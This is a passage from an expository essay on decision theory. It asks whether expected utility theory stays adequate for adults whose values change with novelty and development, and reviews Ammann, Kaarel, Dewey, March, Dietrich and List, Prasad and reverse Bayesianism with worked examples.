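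Most cases are less dramatic. Ammann says that "crisis" often seems the right type of thing but too big, and she and Bagiński also speak of "smaller siblings". The woman who moved to a cottage and found she missed her neighbours' noise went through one of these.

### Whether new understanding brings new values

How often novelty unsettles an agent depends partly on how the novelty fits with what the agent already understands. Benson-Tilsen's *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023) distinguishes four ways it can fit, which he describes as overlapping regions rather than strict categories.

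| Kind of novelty | How it relates to the rest of the mind | Example in a language | Example in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | Fits in alongside existing elements, much as they fit with each other | A new word | A new function |
| Diasystemic | Shifts many existing elements in a patterned way | A change in the grammar | Rewriting the code in a different style that brings out its structure |
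| Parasystemic | Belongs to a tightly connected part that has only loose links to the rest | Scientific jargon | Using a code library |
| Ectosystemic | Stays outside, with hardly any connection | Meeting a foreign language | Exchanging data with a separate system |

Diasystemic novelty is the kind most likely to cause a crisis, since it changes many things at once. But Benson-Tilsen thinks most new ideas are endosystemic. An agent that has no stance towards such an idea at first can often form one by analogy, as with the ice cream.

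Benson-Tilsen also suggests that for most people, the move from Newtonian to quantum mechanics is closer to parasystemic novelty than to an ontological crisis, though writers on such crises sometimes cite it as an example. A physics student keeps her everyday sense of how objects behave, adds Newtonian mechanics and then quantum mechanics, and uses each where it works, and she still wants the same kitchen table. If he is right, a person's beliefs can change radically without changing her values. But he offers the essay as research notes and argues mostly from analogies, so it is weak evidence about how often crises happen.

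Elsewhere he gives several reasons to expect that new understanding will bring new values. One is that people let their understanding guide them without checking it. An electrician mostly trusts the laws of circuits, because deriving them again each time she used them would take too long. Knowledge also serves purposes other than the one for which people sought it. Scientists first studied radioactive materials out of curiosity and in the hope of abundant energy, and their work made nuclear weapons possible. And values depend on concepts. A utility function assigns numbers to possible worlds, so a change in an agent's concepts changes the worlds it can conceive of and therefore the values it could have.

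He concludes that a mind that wants a lot of new understanding faces a dilemma. It can fully absorb the understanding, in which case its values will drift, or keep the understanding separate, which in effect lets in a second agent with which it will be in conflict.

But Benson-Tilsen also says it is not clear that new understanding has to change values, and he suggests the cautious policy as a way an agent might avoid this. He adds that when someone has an idea and works it into her thinking, roughly the same agency is present before and after. He also uses "values" very broadly, to cover more or less any way that parts of a mind control each other or the world. In that sense the electrician's values change whenever she learns a new rule, but her ranking of outcomes may stay the same. The point about concepts matters most for expected utility theory, because it concerns which things the utility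 function covers. Even this point shows only that new values become possible. A hiker who learns to tell two kinds of moss apart could now prefer one to the other, but she may remain indifferent between them.

Ammann goes further and suggests that beliefs and values are the same type of thing, so every change in belief is also a change in values, though often too small to show in the agent's behavior. If so, everyone's values change every day. But a change that never affects a choice is no reason to stop using expected utility theory, so her argument still depends on some changes in values being large enough to affect choices.

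### Kaarel on endless thinking

The argument from novelty also requires that agents keep encountering novelty after childhood. In *An Advent of Thought* (2025), a writer who publishes as Kaarel argues that novelty never runs out. Kaarel calls an undertaking infinite if, after any finite amount of progress, more genuine novelty remains than the agent has already dealt with.

A problem can have infinitely many pieces left and still be almost completely solved. Suppose that solving it means collecting pieces with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Their total weight is only 2, so about 99.9% of the work is done after the first ten. If every piece has a weight of 1 instead, the amount left is infinite after any finite number of pieces. Kaarel claims that mathematics and the question of how one should think are both like the second case.

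The claim about mathematics is largely an assertion, and Kaarel admits that it depends on how one measures progress. Mathematics may be finite for someone who only wants a proof of one particular theorem. The series gives its claims a typical probability of at least 85%, but also expresses a worry that all of them are wrong.

*2 infinitude spreads*, a note in the series, extends the argument to ethics and to the nature of valuing. Its main idea is that solving some philosophical problems would require holding fixed some major part of how one thinks, which one will probably want to change later. Kaarel applies this to writing down axioms for ethics. Mathematicians can build almost all of their subject on one standard set of axioms, and many other sets would do just as well. A formal system of ethics would have to be fit to guide action, which is a much stricter requirement. It would also have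 to contain our understanding as well as our values. Since we should stay open to new ways of thinking, it would start to go out of date as soon as we wrote it, as would a utility function fixed at the age of twenty-five.

Kaarel planned ten further notes on values but had not published them when the first eight appeared in March 2025. The step from endless thinking to endlessly changing values is therefore the least developed part of the argument, although the strong thesis depends on it most.

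*5 confusion isn't going away* comes closer to expected utility theory. Kaarel accepts that people become less confused about any particular question. But their interests grow along with their understanding, and they are drawn to whatever still confuses them, so there is probably no general trend towards less confusion. The note compares what one understands to a growing ball, with the confusing things near its surface. About 27% of a ball's volume lies within a tenth of its radius from the surface in three dimensions, and about 99.5% in fifty. So as a high-dimensional ball grows, each point in it ends up deep inside, but most of the volume is always near the surface. Kaarel offers this mainly as a way to picture the question and doesn't claim it proves anything.

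In the same note, Kaarel argues that nobody can turn all confusion into probabilities over statements in some perfectly clear language, because there are probably many useful ways to be confused. Expected utility theory requires this conversion, since it represents everything the agent is unsure of as a probability over a fixed set of possibilities. Kaarel doesn't object to assigning probabilities to fairly clear statements, as people do in prediction markets, so the theory could work well for many of an adult's decisions even if Kaarel is right.

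### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes grants that there are endlessly many things to learn and strategies for thinking about them. But he says a finite learning algorithm, which people could in principle understand, can find them all, and that the human genome builds one into the brain. The algorithm will have settings with no uniquely right values. For example, a learner that has seen A, B and C in that order twice may or may not expect C the next time it sees A and B. Byrnes thinks a wide range of settings would work. Nobody found the best settings for AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, but it became far better than any human player.

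Kaarel replies that adults use much more to do mathematics than evolution gives a fetus directly, and so doubts that the important part is already there at birth. Another commenter points out that nobody has written down the brain's learning algorithm, and adds that evidence cannot confirm a hypothesis the learner cannot form. A chimpanzee would not arrive at general relativity however much data it saw.

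Byrnes's objection is about whether thinking can be understood, and it does less damage to the strong thesis than it might seem to. Suppose that people are born with a fixed procedure that forms their attitudes to whatever they meet. The procedure would be finite, but the attitudes it formed would keep changing as people met new things, and a utility function describes only those attitudes. The same procedure would operate in childhood and old age, which is close to Ammann's second reason for the strong thesis, that agents never stop developing. So Byrnes could be right about the algorithm, and expected utility theory could still leave out the part of the agent that explains its values.

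### New predicates at every step

The economists Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, give a formal definition of a world that keeps producing novelty. At each time t, a person has a set of predicates Pₜ, which are the qualities and kinds of object she can describe, along with a theory of how the world works and a model for making decisions. Her situation is open-ended if each step adds at least one predicate that she did not have before:

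Pₜ₊₁ \ Pₜ ≠ ∅ for every t.

The left-hand side stands for everything in the later set that is missing from the earlier one. A shopkeeper in 1985 could describe her shop as busy, well stocked or close to the station. If she later came to describe it as "easy to find online", that would add a predicate, whereas finding out that it was busier than she had thought would not.

Devereaux and Koppl use an existing classification of novelty into three degrees. The mildest changes the value of a variable, as when someone becomes more averse to risk. A stronger kind changes the model, such as by adding a variable or changing the form of the utility function. The strongest changes the theory behind the model, and only this kind makes a system open-ended. An adult could therefore change her preferences quite a lot without encountering this strongest kind of novelty.

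They also draw on the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things that do not yet exist but are within reach of what does. They cite Kauffman and Roli, among others, for the view that nobody can list in advance what an open-ended process will produce. Each step brings further steps within reach, so a list made today would leave out whatever depends on later inventions. If these things can't be listed, nobody can give each of them a utility beforehand. The shopkeeper could at most assign one utility to "something I have not thought of". Decision theorists have proposed formal rules for revising such assignments later.

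Devereaux and Koppl prove that a person cannot in general derive her later theories from her earlier ones, even if she is perfectly rational by the usual standards at every step. This supports the claim that foresight cannot remove the problem. But they assume that new predicates keep arriving, so their proof cannot show that this happens in anyone's actual life. A new predicate also might not matter to the person who acquires it.

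How they define a period limits what the result shows about adults. A period lasts as long as the person's current theory still seems to apply to her world, and a new one starts when novelty forces her to revise it. "New predicates at every step" is therefore true by definition, and a step could last an afternoon or forty years. They say that a rational agent may reasonably use a simple, static theory within a period. If a woman's current period began when she was thirty and lasts until she dies, expected utility theory could serve her for most of her adult life.

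### Values that new facts do not reach

An agent can keep learning new facts forever without changing its basic values. Suppose an investor who cares only about how much money he has when he retires hears for the first time of weather derivatives, which are contracts that pay out according to rainfall or temperature. He has to find out what they are likely to earn, but he already knows how much he values money. Once he knows the odds, he can use his existing utility function to work out what the contracts are worth to him. The premise that agents keep meeting things they have no stance towards is false of him, because he already had a stance towards every possible investment.

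Kaarel describes an even simpler case, in which someone wakes each morning in a locked room and gets a reward for pressing a button. This is not an infinite undertaking, however many mornings there are. But Kaarel has to rule out the possibility that the person starts to wonder what counts as "that button" or as "pressing" it. The investor could have the same trouble if his country replaced its currency, or if he began to ask what he wanted the money for. So a basic value protects an agent from novelty only while the agent can tell what satisfies it.

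This reply to Ammann works well for agents with one clear, general aim, but most people have many aims, some of them vague. To tell whether a new thing affects a person's basic values, we can ask whether she would know how much she wanted it if she knew all its effects. A retired engineer might learn everything about life in a shared house, including how happy she would be there, and still have to work out whether she wanted to live like that. If so, she lacked more than information about means. But if a full description were enough for her to decide, this would be a case of ordinary learning, which expected utility theory handles without difficulty.

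### How often, and for how long

Even an agent with vague and varied values may die before it encounters anything that unsettles them. Ammann concedes this, so she treats the frequency of ontological crises as an empirical question. She asks how many more a person can expect after the age of 25, 50 or 75, and whether people in the eighteenth century had fewer than people do now. She thinks these questions are hard to answer conclusively because the relevant evidence is hard to observe. Her bet that ontological crises and similar but smaller events are frequent rests on general impressions. Long-term surveys of adults' values provide some evidence, but surveys that repeat the same questions may miss concerns those questions don't cover.

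If crises turned out to be rare, there could be more than one explanation. Ammann wonders whether agents work to avoid things that would force them to revise their concepts. A man who reads one newspaper and takes every holiday in the same village may have stable preferences because he has arranged his life to keep them so. Expected utility theory might predict his choices well, but his stability would depend on the village, and he could lose it even late in life if the only hotel closed. If crises turned out to be common, Ammann would want to know how people cope with them so well.

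Ammann asks how often crises happen, but it also matters how long they last. Suppose, very roughly, that the theory stops applying to someone when a crisis begins and applies again once she has settled her new preferences. If she has a crisis every twenty years and takes a year to settle each one, the theory doesn't apply to her for 5% of her adult life. If she has a crisis every two years and still takes a year to settle each one, the figure is 50%, but if she settles each one within a week, it is only about 1%. The number of decisions each crisis affects matters too, since the collector can still choose his groceries while he wonders what to do about his panels.

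Even without these numbers, the argument from novelty shows that reaching adulthood cannot guarantee that expected utility theory will continue to apply. An agent may have complete and consistent preferences over everything it has thought of and still meet something new that they don't cover. This refutes the weak thesis if that thesis says the theory must be adequate for every adult agent. A defender can fall back on the weaker claim that the theory is adequate for most adults most of the time, and the argument gives no reason to reject this. The argument also doesn't show that the theory fails adults in the same way as it fails children. A child has to form most of her values from very little, while an adult who meets something new can usually compare it with many things she already cares about.

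## Accounts of rationality that explain how values are formed

Ammann's other argument for the strong thesis is that the process by which agents develop never stops. This argument would apply even to an adult who never encountered anything new. If expected utility theory is unsuitable for a child because it leaves out how she came to have her preferences, it is unsuitable for an adult for the same reason.

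### Values inferred from choices

Part of Ammann's complaint is about how people use expected utility theory. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, she says people forget that they inferred a preference from behaviour, and start to treat it as a thing inside the agent that produces the behaviour. Suppose a man sees his neighbour walk to work every day, even in the rain, and concludes that she prefers walking to taking the bus. If he then says she walks because she prefers it, he seems to be explaining her behaviour, but all he knows about her preference is that she walks. Ammann grants that the theory isn't meant to describe how an agent's practical reasoning works, but she objects when people use it as if it were.

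An inferred preference can still help predict choices. The traveller's utility of 3/4 for Bangkok came from one lottery and predicted her choices about others. Similarly, someone who watches a harbour for a month can predict next week's tides without considering the moon. But to explain why the neighbour walks, the man would need evidence besides her walking, such as that buses give her headaches.

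People may sometimes have no earlier preference to discover. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe evidence that people often form their preferences when asked about them. Choosing between two things and putting a price on each should reveal the same ranking, but people's answers differ systematically. If someone forms a preference while answering a question, that preference cannot have caused her earlier actions.

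Ammann suggests thinking of an agent as having a structure that produces actions when it meets an environment. On this view, "belief" and "value" describe aspects of the relation between the structure and the environment, and they differ in their direction of fit. A belief is like a thermometer's reading, which is wrong if it doesn't match the room. A value is like a thermostat's setting, since the heating changes the room if the two don't match. This avoids the circle, but it is a way of describing agents and doesn't yet explain why a particular agent values what it does.

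### Persisting, being selected and having reasons

When Bagiński asks what the process of development consists of, Ammann says she mostly doesn't know. She approaches the question by asking what constrains the process, and names three sources.

The most basic account starts from what a thing must do to persist. Ammann draws it from the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that began in neuroscience. Roughly, the principle holds that anything that lasts as a distinct thing must behave as though it keeps track of the parts of its surroundings that affect it. A bacterium that stopped responding to the salt in the water around it would soon die. Bagiński doubts that it helps to credit something so simple with a view of the world. Ammann admits that the mathematics rules out very little. She compares it to the theory of evolution, which is true but doesn't predict what a particular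 mouse's offspring will look like.

Natural selection is another source of values. It acts on anything that varies and passes on its features, and it leaves agents with values shaped by their ancestors' conditions. People probably like sugar because their ancestors benefited from seeking ripe fruit, and they still like it now that sugar is easy to get.

The third process that shapes agents is reason. An agent that can compare options in its head can notice that its preferences conflict, and can reject a plan without dying from carrying it out. Ammann thinks this is fundamentally the same mechanism as natural selection, but operating inside the mind. Expected utility theory belongs under reason. She accepts that its demands have force, including the argument that agents should keep their goals fixed, but she doesn't think they are all that shapes an agent. She ranks none of the three processes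 above the others, and expects each to influence real agents in an impure form.

This is a reasonable list of places to look, but it is very general and doesn't explain how, for example, a woman of forty comes to care about dry-stone walls.

### Ends that people find by acting

The American philosopher John Dewey made a more definite proposal in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He defines an end as a foreseen consequence that influences a person's deliberation and finally stops it by giving her enough stimulus to act. An end therefore forms during an activity and marks a point where the activity changes direction. Dewey thinks philosophers are wrong to picture ends as targets that lie beyond the activity and exist before it starts.

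In a later chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey argues that thinking about the future matters mainly because it guides present work. His example is building a house, which seems to have a fixed goal. The builder has a plan, based on what he remembers of living in houses, what materials cost and how he expects to use the rooms. But he may die before he finishes, lose his money or have to move, and if he tried to provide for all of this he would never start building. Once the house is finished, it becomes a means to other activities.

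Suppose the builder gives the house a large dining room because his parents had one. After two winters he notices that everyone eats in the kitchen, and that he likes it that way, so he turns the dining room into a workshop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought people should test value judgments in this way, by living in accordance with them and seeing whether the results are more satisfactory than those of the alternatives. He rejected the idea that value judgments should be tested against a fixed standard outside human conduct, such as divine commands or pure reason.

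A defender of expected utility theory can ask what "satisfactory" means here. If the builder has the same standard of satisfaction throughout, the theory fits him well. He had a utility function over ways of living and was wrong about which room would give him the life he preferred. If his standard changes as he lives in the house, the case is harder for the theory, but also for Dewey, because the builder may approve of the result only because living there changed him. Dewey's account is most plausible between these two cases, when the builder starts with some idea of what he wants and the idea gets clearer as he acts on it.

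James March, who studied how organizations make decisions, reached a similar view. *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971) lists three articles of faith in modern societies: that purposes exist before actions, that people should act consistently with their beliefs and roles, and that they should decide by calculating consequences instead of relying on intuition or tradition. March thinks the belief about purposes is often badly wrong as a description, because people and organizations frequently act before they discover their goals.

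For example, a charity might open a soup kitchen to feed the hungry and find that half the visitors have food at home and come for the company. Within a few years, it might be running a chess club and a choir. Its annual report will probably list companionship among its founding aims, since people expect an organization to explain what it does by goals it already had. This is another example of Ammann's circle, here in the charity's account of itself.

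March (1978) argues in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* that choosing rationally requires guessing both what will happen and what one will want when it does. By then, economists had spent two decades adapting their theory to people's limited ability to predict consequences, under the name of bounded rationality, but were only starting to adapt it to their limited ability to predict their own preferences.

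An agent can try to treat both guesses alike by assigning probabilities to its possible future tastes. The charity's founders could have done this if they had thought of companionship as something they might come to value. They would also have had to decide how much a goal they did not yet have should count. The standard axioms don't settle that, because they concern a single preference ordering.

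### Preferences from properties

Dewey and March describe how ends change but give no rules for deriving one set of preferences from another. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, supply such rules. They assume that people want a thing because of its properties, and that nobody attends to every property at once. Someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food for its health benefits and lose interest in whether it tastes rich.

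The model has two ingredients. One is the agent's motivational state M, the set of properties that currently move her. The other is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. Write M(x) for the set of properties in M that the option x has. Then

the agent likes x at least as much as y in state M if and only if M(x) ranks at least as high as M(y).

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes, each of which is either sweet or not and either healthy or not. Suppose that the agent's weighing relation is

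{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { },

where the empty brackets stand for having neither property. Her preferences then depend on what she is attending to:

| Properties that move her | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither |
| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie for first place and the other two tie for last |
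| Health | The two healthy cakes tie for first place and the other two tie for last |
| Neither | All four tie |

She might choose between the cake that is only sweet and the one that is only healthy. If she is thinking just about sweetness, the sweet cake has {sweet} and the healthy one has { }, so she prefers the sweet cake. If she then remembers her health as well, she compares {sweet} with {healthy} and prefers the healthy one. Her preference has reversed without any change in the weighing relation.

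Dietrich and List show that a single weighing relation generates an agent's preferences across all her motivational states if and only if those preferences meet two conditions. First, she is indifferent between options that do not differ in any property that moves her. Second, if she starts attending to a further property that neither of two options has, her preference between them stays the same. The result assumes that whenever two sets of properties could each be her motivational state, the set of properties they have in common could be too.

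Dietrich and List think that some cases, but not all, can be explained by saying that her deeper preferences were fixed and she merely learned something about the cakes. This explanation requires her to have given some probability beforehand to every outcome that later mattered to her, so she could never have been unaware of one, and to be consistent over time. Their counterexample is a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he knows how the wine will strike him once he is inside. He expects his preferences to change there, but not because he will learn anything about wine.

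In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes Dietrich and List's model as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method of scoring options by their attributes, with the addition that the attributes can vary. He likes this addition but objects that Dietrich and List don't give an informative account of what makes a property one that moves the agent. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup moved you would predict the same choice. One could rule this out by stipulating that the relevant properties are the agent's reasons for her preferences, but then the model presupposes her reasons and cannot explain what they are.

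So Ammann's charge of circularity can return at the level of properties. Dietrich and List partly answer this by linking motivational states to circumstances that an observer can identify independently, such as an illness, a social role or the wording of the question. Serving the coffee in the blue cup would be one such test. Even the modest assumption that at most three properties can move the agent at once limits her to eight levels of preference, since three properties allow only 2 × 2 × 2 combinations. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, work out more fully which patterns of choice this kind of explanation permits.

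However, the model doesn't fully explain where values come from. Dietrich and List say that an agent forms preferences by adopting a motivational state, and that she must also take on a weighing relation in the first place, but they leave open how she acquires that relation. For example, the model doesn't explain how a five-year-old who has never thought about health comes to rank {healthy} against {sweet}.

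Dietrich and List's account is still very useful for judging Ammann's argument, because it describes a process that could work the same way at age five and at age fifty. It shows that an agent's preferences can keep forming and changing while always satisfying the completeness and transitivity axioms. Dietrich and List consider only choices without uncertainty, so the independence and continuity axioms don't come up.

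Such an agent may still lose money. Suppose she has the cake that is only sweet. A trader shows her a poster about heart disease, and she pays a penny to swap her cake for the one that is only healthy. Then he opens the door of a bakery, the smell makes her forget about health, and she pays a penny to swap back. She has no cycle in her preferences at any one time, unlike the girl with the apple, and she hasn't discovered anything, unlike the woman who returned from the cottage.

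### Preferences from local judgments

Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, changes the theorem itself to cover someone whose preferences depend on how much she has worked out so far. Prasad drops the completeness assumption and answers "Does she prefer A to B?" with a region, which is the set of stages of knowledge at which she can confirm the preference.

Prasad allows only sets of stages that correspond to something a person could observe or prove. Mathematicians call these open sets. For example, nobody can confirm that a room is at exactly 20 degrees with a thermometer that only narrows the temperature down to an interval, so that condition would not qualify.

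For example, a customer might be choosing between two encryption systems. System A is better if a certain mathematical conjecture is true, and system B is better if it is false. At stage 0 nobody has settled the conjecture, at stage 1 someone has proved it, and at stage 2 someone has refuted it. The customer prefers A at stage 1 and B at stage 2. At stage 0 she can't compare them yet, so she doesn't prefer either. She isn't indifferent, because in Prasad's framework indifference would mean that no further information could lead her to prefer one of them.

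This is enough to make the classical theorem fail. Prasad requires utilities to vary continuously from stage to stage, so that nobody can learn from a utility something she couldn't have confirmed. In this example, the only region that contains stage 0 is the one with all three stages, and a utility that is continuous over that region must be the same at every stage. But representing the customer's preferences requires A's utility to be higher than B's at stage 1 and lower at stage 2. No pair of constant utilities can meet this requirement, even though her preferences satisfy Prasad's versions of the ordering, independence and continuity axioms.

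Prasad restores the theorem with an extra condition. Around every stage, the agent must either be able to rank at least one pair of lotteries or be indifferent between all of them. She then has a utility function near each stage, with its scale set by a pair of lotteries, as Amsterdam and Cardiff did for the traveller. These local functions combine into one if the same pair can set the scale at every stage, but they may not if she can rank only Amsterdam and Cardiff in one region of stages and only Delhi and Edinburgh in another.

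An obvious objection is that the customer should give the conjecture a probability, say 80%, and calculate, as Savage would have her do. Prasad leaves the question of whether one can treat stages of knowledge as Savage's states to a separate paper. The example therefore shows only that she might reasonably lack a complete ranking at stage 0, not that she couldn't have one.

As a model of growing up, Prasad's version favours the weak thesis. It requires a confirmed preference to survive all further information. As the agent learns, her values can become more definite and gaps in them can close, but she never retracts a preference. Someone like the woman with the cottage could not say she preferred it until she was sure no discovery could change her mind, and an adult who followed this rule could seldom say she preferred anything.

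The framework also takes local judgments as given. It shows how to combine them but does not explain why the customer wants secure messages. Prasad cites the statistician Glenn Shafer for a more demanding idea of a constructive theory, in which people first form judgments of probability and value and then derive their preferences from those judgments. Shafer doubts that expected utility theory can provide this.

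### A different question

Defenders of expected utility theory can accept almost all of these accounts. Their main reply to Ammann is that a theory of how preferences arise and a theory of what consistency requires can both be true because they address different questions.

Suppose a woman believes that Lisbon is west of Madrid, Madrid is west of Valencia, and Valencia is west of Lisbon. A psychologist might trace these beliefs to a teacher, a film and a misprinted map, and correctly predict that she will keep forming beliefs this way for the rest of her life, but the three beliefs still can't all be true. Similarly, a full history of how the girl at the market came to like apples, bananas and carrots would not stop her from losing pennies. Bagiński makes a related comparison with Bayesian epistemology, which has difficulty explaining where a reasoner's first probabilities come from. Few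 people conclude from this that one shouldn't update on evidence.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that preferences need not be consistent because they have a history. Ammann doesn't think this, since she counts reason among her constraints. She objects that people treat a theory of consistency as a theory of agents.

But the reply leaves out a third question, about which ways of forming preferences are good. This isn't a question of psychology, and consistency doesn't settle it. The gallstone patient and the woman outside the bakery both change their preferences because different properties start to motivate them. In Dietrich and List's model the two changes have the same form, and both people can satisfy the ordering axioms throughout. Most people would still say that only the patient has changed her mind for a good reason.

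Dietrich and List distinguish formal from substantive rationality, which lets an observer judge a person against a standard for which properties should motivate her in a given situation, or for how she should weigh them. That standard has to come from outside the model. Ammann prefers to judge a change in values by how it came about rather than by the resulting values, because she thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which to assess those values. She admits that most parenting would fail strict versions of her autonomy-based test, and she sees this as a reason to look for a better test.

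### Whether the same process brings the same failure

Whether Ammann's second argument works depends on why expected utility theory fails for children. One possible reason is that it doesn't explain where their preferences come from. This is just as true of adults, so the failure does last a lifetime, as the strong thesis claims. But a theory that doesn't explain how an adult's preferences formed can still be a reliable guide to that adult's choices for many years, even while those preferences are slowly changing.

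The other possible reason is that children's preferences are too incomplete or unstable for any utility function to represent. If so, the argument fails, because the same process can have different results at different ages. A sixty-year-old who has been learning what he likes by trying things since childhood may have a nearly complete ranking of foods, which the occasional new dish will hardly alter. Ammann would need evidence that the process keeps producing large gaps or rapid changes, not just that it continues.

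In general, then, "the same process continues" shows that the theory is incomplete, not that it is mistaken about adults. An important exception, which Dewey and March both point towards, is a choice that forms the preferences by which the agent will judge it. Suppose a woman of forty-five has to retrain and can become a nurse or a carpenter. She has no view about which life is better, and she knows that within a few years she will be glad of whichever she picked. The formula needs a utility for each life before she chooses, but her present preferences don't supply one, and her later preferences will endorse either choice. A boy of seven choosing between football and the violin is in much the same position. For choices like these, the theory fails the adult for the same reason it fails the child, and how much that matters depends on how many of them an adult still has to make.

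## Decision theory when new possibilities come into view

The woman choosing between nursing and carpentry knows what her options are, but people often discover an option, or a way an option could turn out, after they have settled their preferences about everything else. Several decision theorists have tried to extend expected utility theory to cover how a rational agent should move from her old set of possibilities to a larger one. If they could specify this exactly, the argument from novelty would be much weaker, because the theory would then cover the discovery as well as the choices before and after it.

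### Why Bayes' rule cannot introduce a possibility

By Bayes' rule, an agent that learns E should change its probability for any proposition X to

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E).

This requires the agent to have a probability for "X and E" beforehand. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking. He could not have considered discovering a new continent, so he had no probability for it that Bayes' rule could update.

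Saying that Columbus gave the new continent a probability of zero doesn't help, because the top line of the formula would then be zero too, and the probability would stay at zero whatever he learned. It would also misdescribe him. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives a possibility a probability of zero is certain that it is false, and would happily bet everything she owns against it. Columbus had never conceived of the continent, so he had no attitude to such a bet.

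Bayes' rule can only move probability among the possibilities an agent already has. Their probabilities already add up to 1, so the agent must lower some of them to give a new possibility any probability, and it needs some other rule to decide how much to lower each one.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's answer, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2013, is that every old possibility gives up the same proportion.

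They build states out of acts and consequences. A state assigns one consequence to each available act, so two acts with two possible consequences make 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, as Europeans did when syphilis became a possible result of sex, there are 3² = 9 states, including the four old ones. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, and each old state splits in two. An agent can also discover that an act it already knew of can lead to a consequence it already knew of. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, without knowing that mosquitoes bred in the bowls and carried yellow fever. A doctor who had thought this link impossible would have to raise its probability from zero to accept it.

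Karni and Vierø assume that the agent satisfies the standard axioms both before and after a discovery, and they add two axioms to connect the stages. The first is that the discovery does not change how the agent ranks lotteries over the consequences it already knew. The second is that the discovery does not change which of two acts the agent prefers if their consequences differ only in the old states.

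Suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It is indifferent between a bet that adds 4 units of utility in the first state and a bet that adds 6 in the second, because 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6. Then it discovers a third state, in which both bets pay nothing. It must still be indifferent, so its new probabilities p and q for the old states satisfy 4p = 6q, and p is still one and a half times q. In general, for any two old states s and t that the agent considered possible,

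P_new(s) / P_new(t) = P_old(s) / P_old(t).

Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism", because an agent that later ruled out the new states and applied Bayes' rule would return to its old probabilities.

For example, a farmer deciding whether to plant apricots or cabbages gives a warm spring a probability of 0.6 and a cold one 0.4. Then a neighbour tells her about a plant disease she had never heard of, and she gives its arrival a probability of 0.25. The other two probabilities shrink by a quarter, to 0.45 and 0.3.

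| | Warm spring | Cold spring | Disease | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.60 | 0.40 | none | | |
| New probability | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | | |
| Apricots | 10 | 0 | −20 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Cabbages | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.55 |

The farmer switches from apricots to cabbages. Reverse Bayesianism fixes only the 3 to 2 ratio between the probabilities of warm and cold springs. She has to supply the 0.25 probability of disease herself, along with the utilities of −20 for apricots and 5 for cabbages if it strikes. Her decision depends on these numbers, so she could follow reverse Bayesianism and plant either crop. Given those utilities, cabbages are the better choice once the probability of disease exceeds about 6%. If she keeps the 0.25 but thinks the disease would do her apricots little harm, so that their utility in that state is above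 0.2, she should still plant apricots.

The axiom about familiar consequences also excludes some discoveries. The woman who moved to a cottage and missed her neighbours' noise reversed her ranking of the flat and the cottage. One could say that she had learned to distinguish consequences she used to treat as one, which is a case of value refinement, but Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't specify how she should value the finer consequences.

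### When the ratios should change

The farmer can preserve the ratio of 3 to 2 between warm and cold springs either among disease-free springs or among all springs, and the two methods can give different probabilities. Suppose the disease has a probability of 0.25 and spreads mostly in warm weather, so that 0.23 of this belongs to warm springs and 0.02 to cold ones. If she preserves the ratio among disease-free springs, they stay at 0.45 for warm and 0.30 for cold, as in the table, and her total probability for a warm spring rises from 0.60 to 0.68. If she preserves it among all springs, that total stays at 0.60, but the disease-free springs come to 0.37 for warm and 0.38 for cold, so a disease-free spring is now slightly more likely to be cold.

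Karni and Vierø use the first method when a discovery adds states and the second when it splits existing ones. Which method applies to the farmer depends on whether "warm spring" used to mean only the kind of warm spring she knew or any warm spring. Before she heard of the disease, she had no reason to distinguish the two meanings.

Becoming aware of something can also be evidence about other things. In an example from Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, a man who thinks he understands a situation fully sees someone acting oddly and concludes that she is irrational. Then he becomes aware of a fact that he had missed. Since he now knows that he did not fully understand the situation, he thinks it more likely that she has a good reason for what she is doing. To see how much this could matter, suppose he started with these probabilities:

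| | She is rational | She is irrational |
|---|---|---|
| He has missed something | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| He has missed nothing | 0.05 | 0.75 |

At first he assigns a probability of 0.20 to her being rational. When he finds that he has missed something, he discards the bottom row, and the probability rises to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The odds that she is rational have changed from 1:4 to 3:1, even though he had considered both that she is rational and that she isn't from the start.

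Halpern and Piermont represent the top row with "shadow propositions", placeholders for things the agent cannot describe. When he becomes aware of something, he replaces a placeholder with it and discards any state that had too few placeholders. If he was previously certain that there was nothing to discover, their model does not constrain his new beliefs.

A defender of fixed ratios can reply that the man's ratio changed because he learned that his understanding was incomplete, while reverse Bayesianism covers only the effect of becoming aware of a possibility. This reply is consistent, but it narrows the rule a good deal, because people usually become aware of a possibility and learn something about it in the same conversation, as the farmer did.

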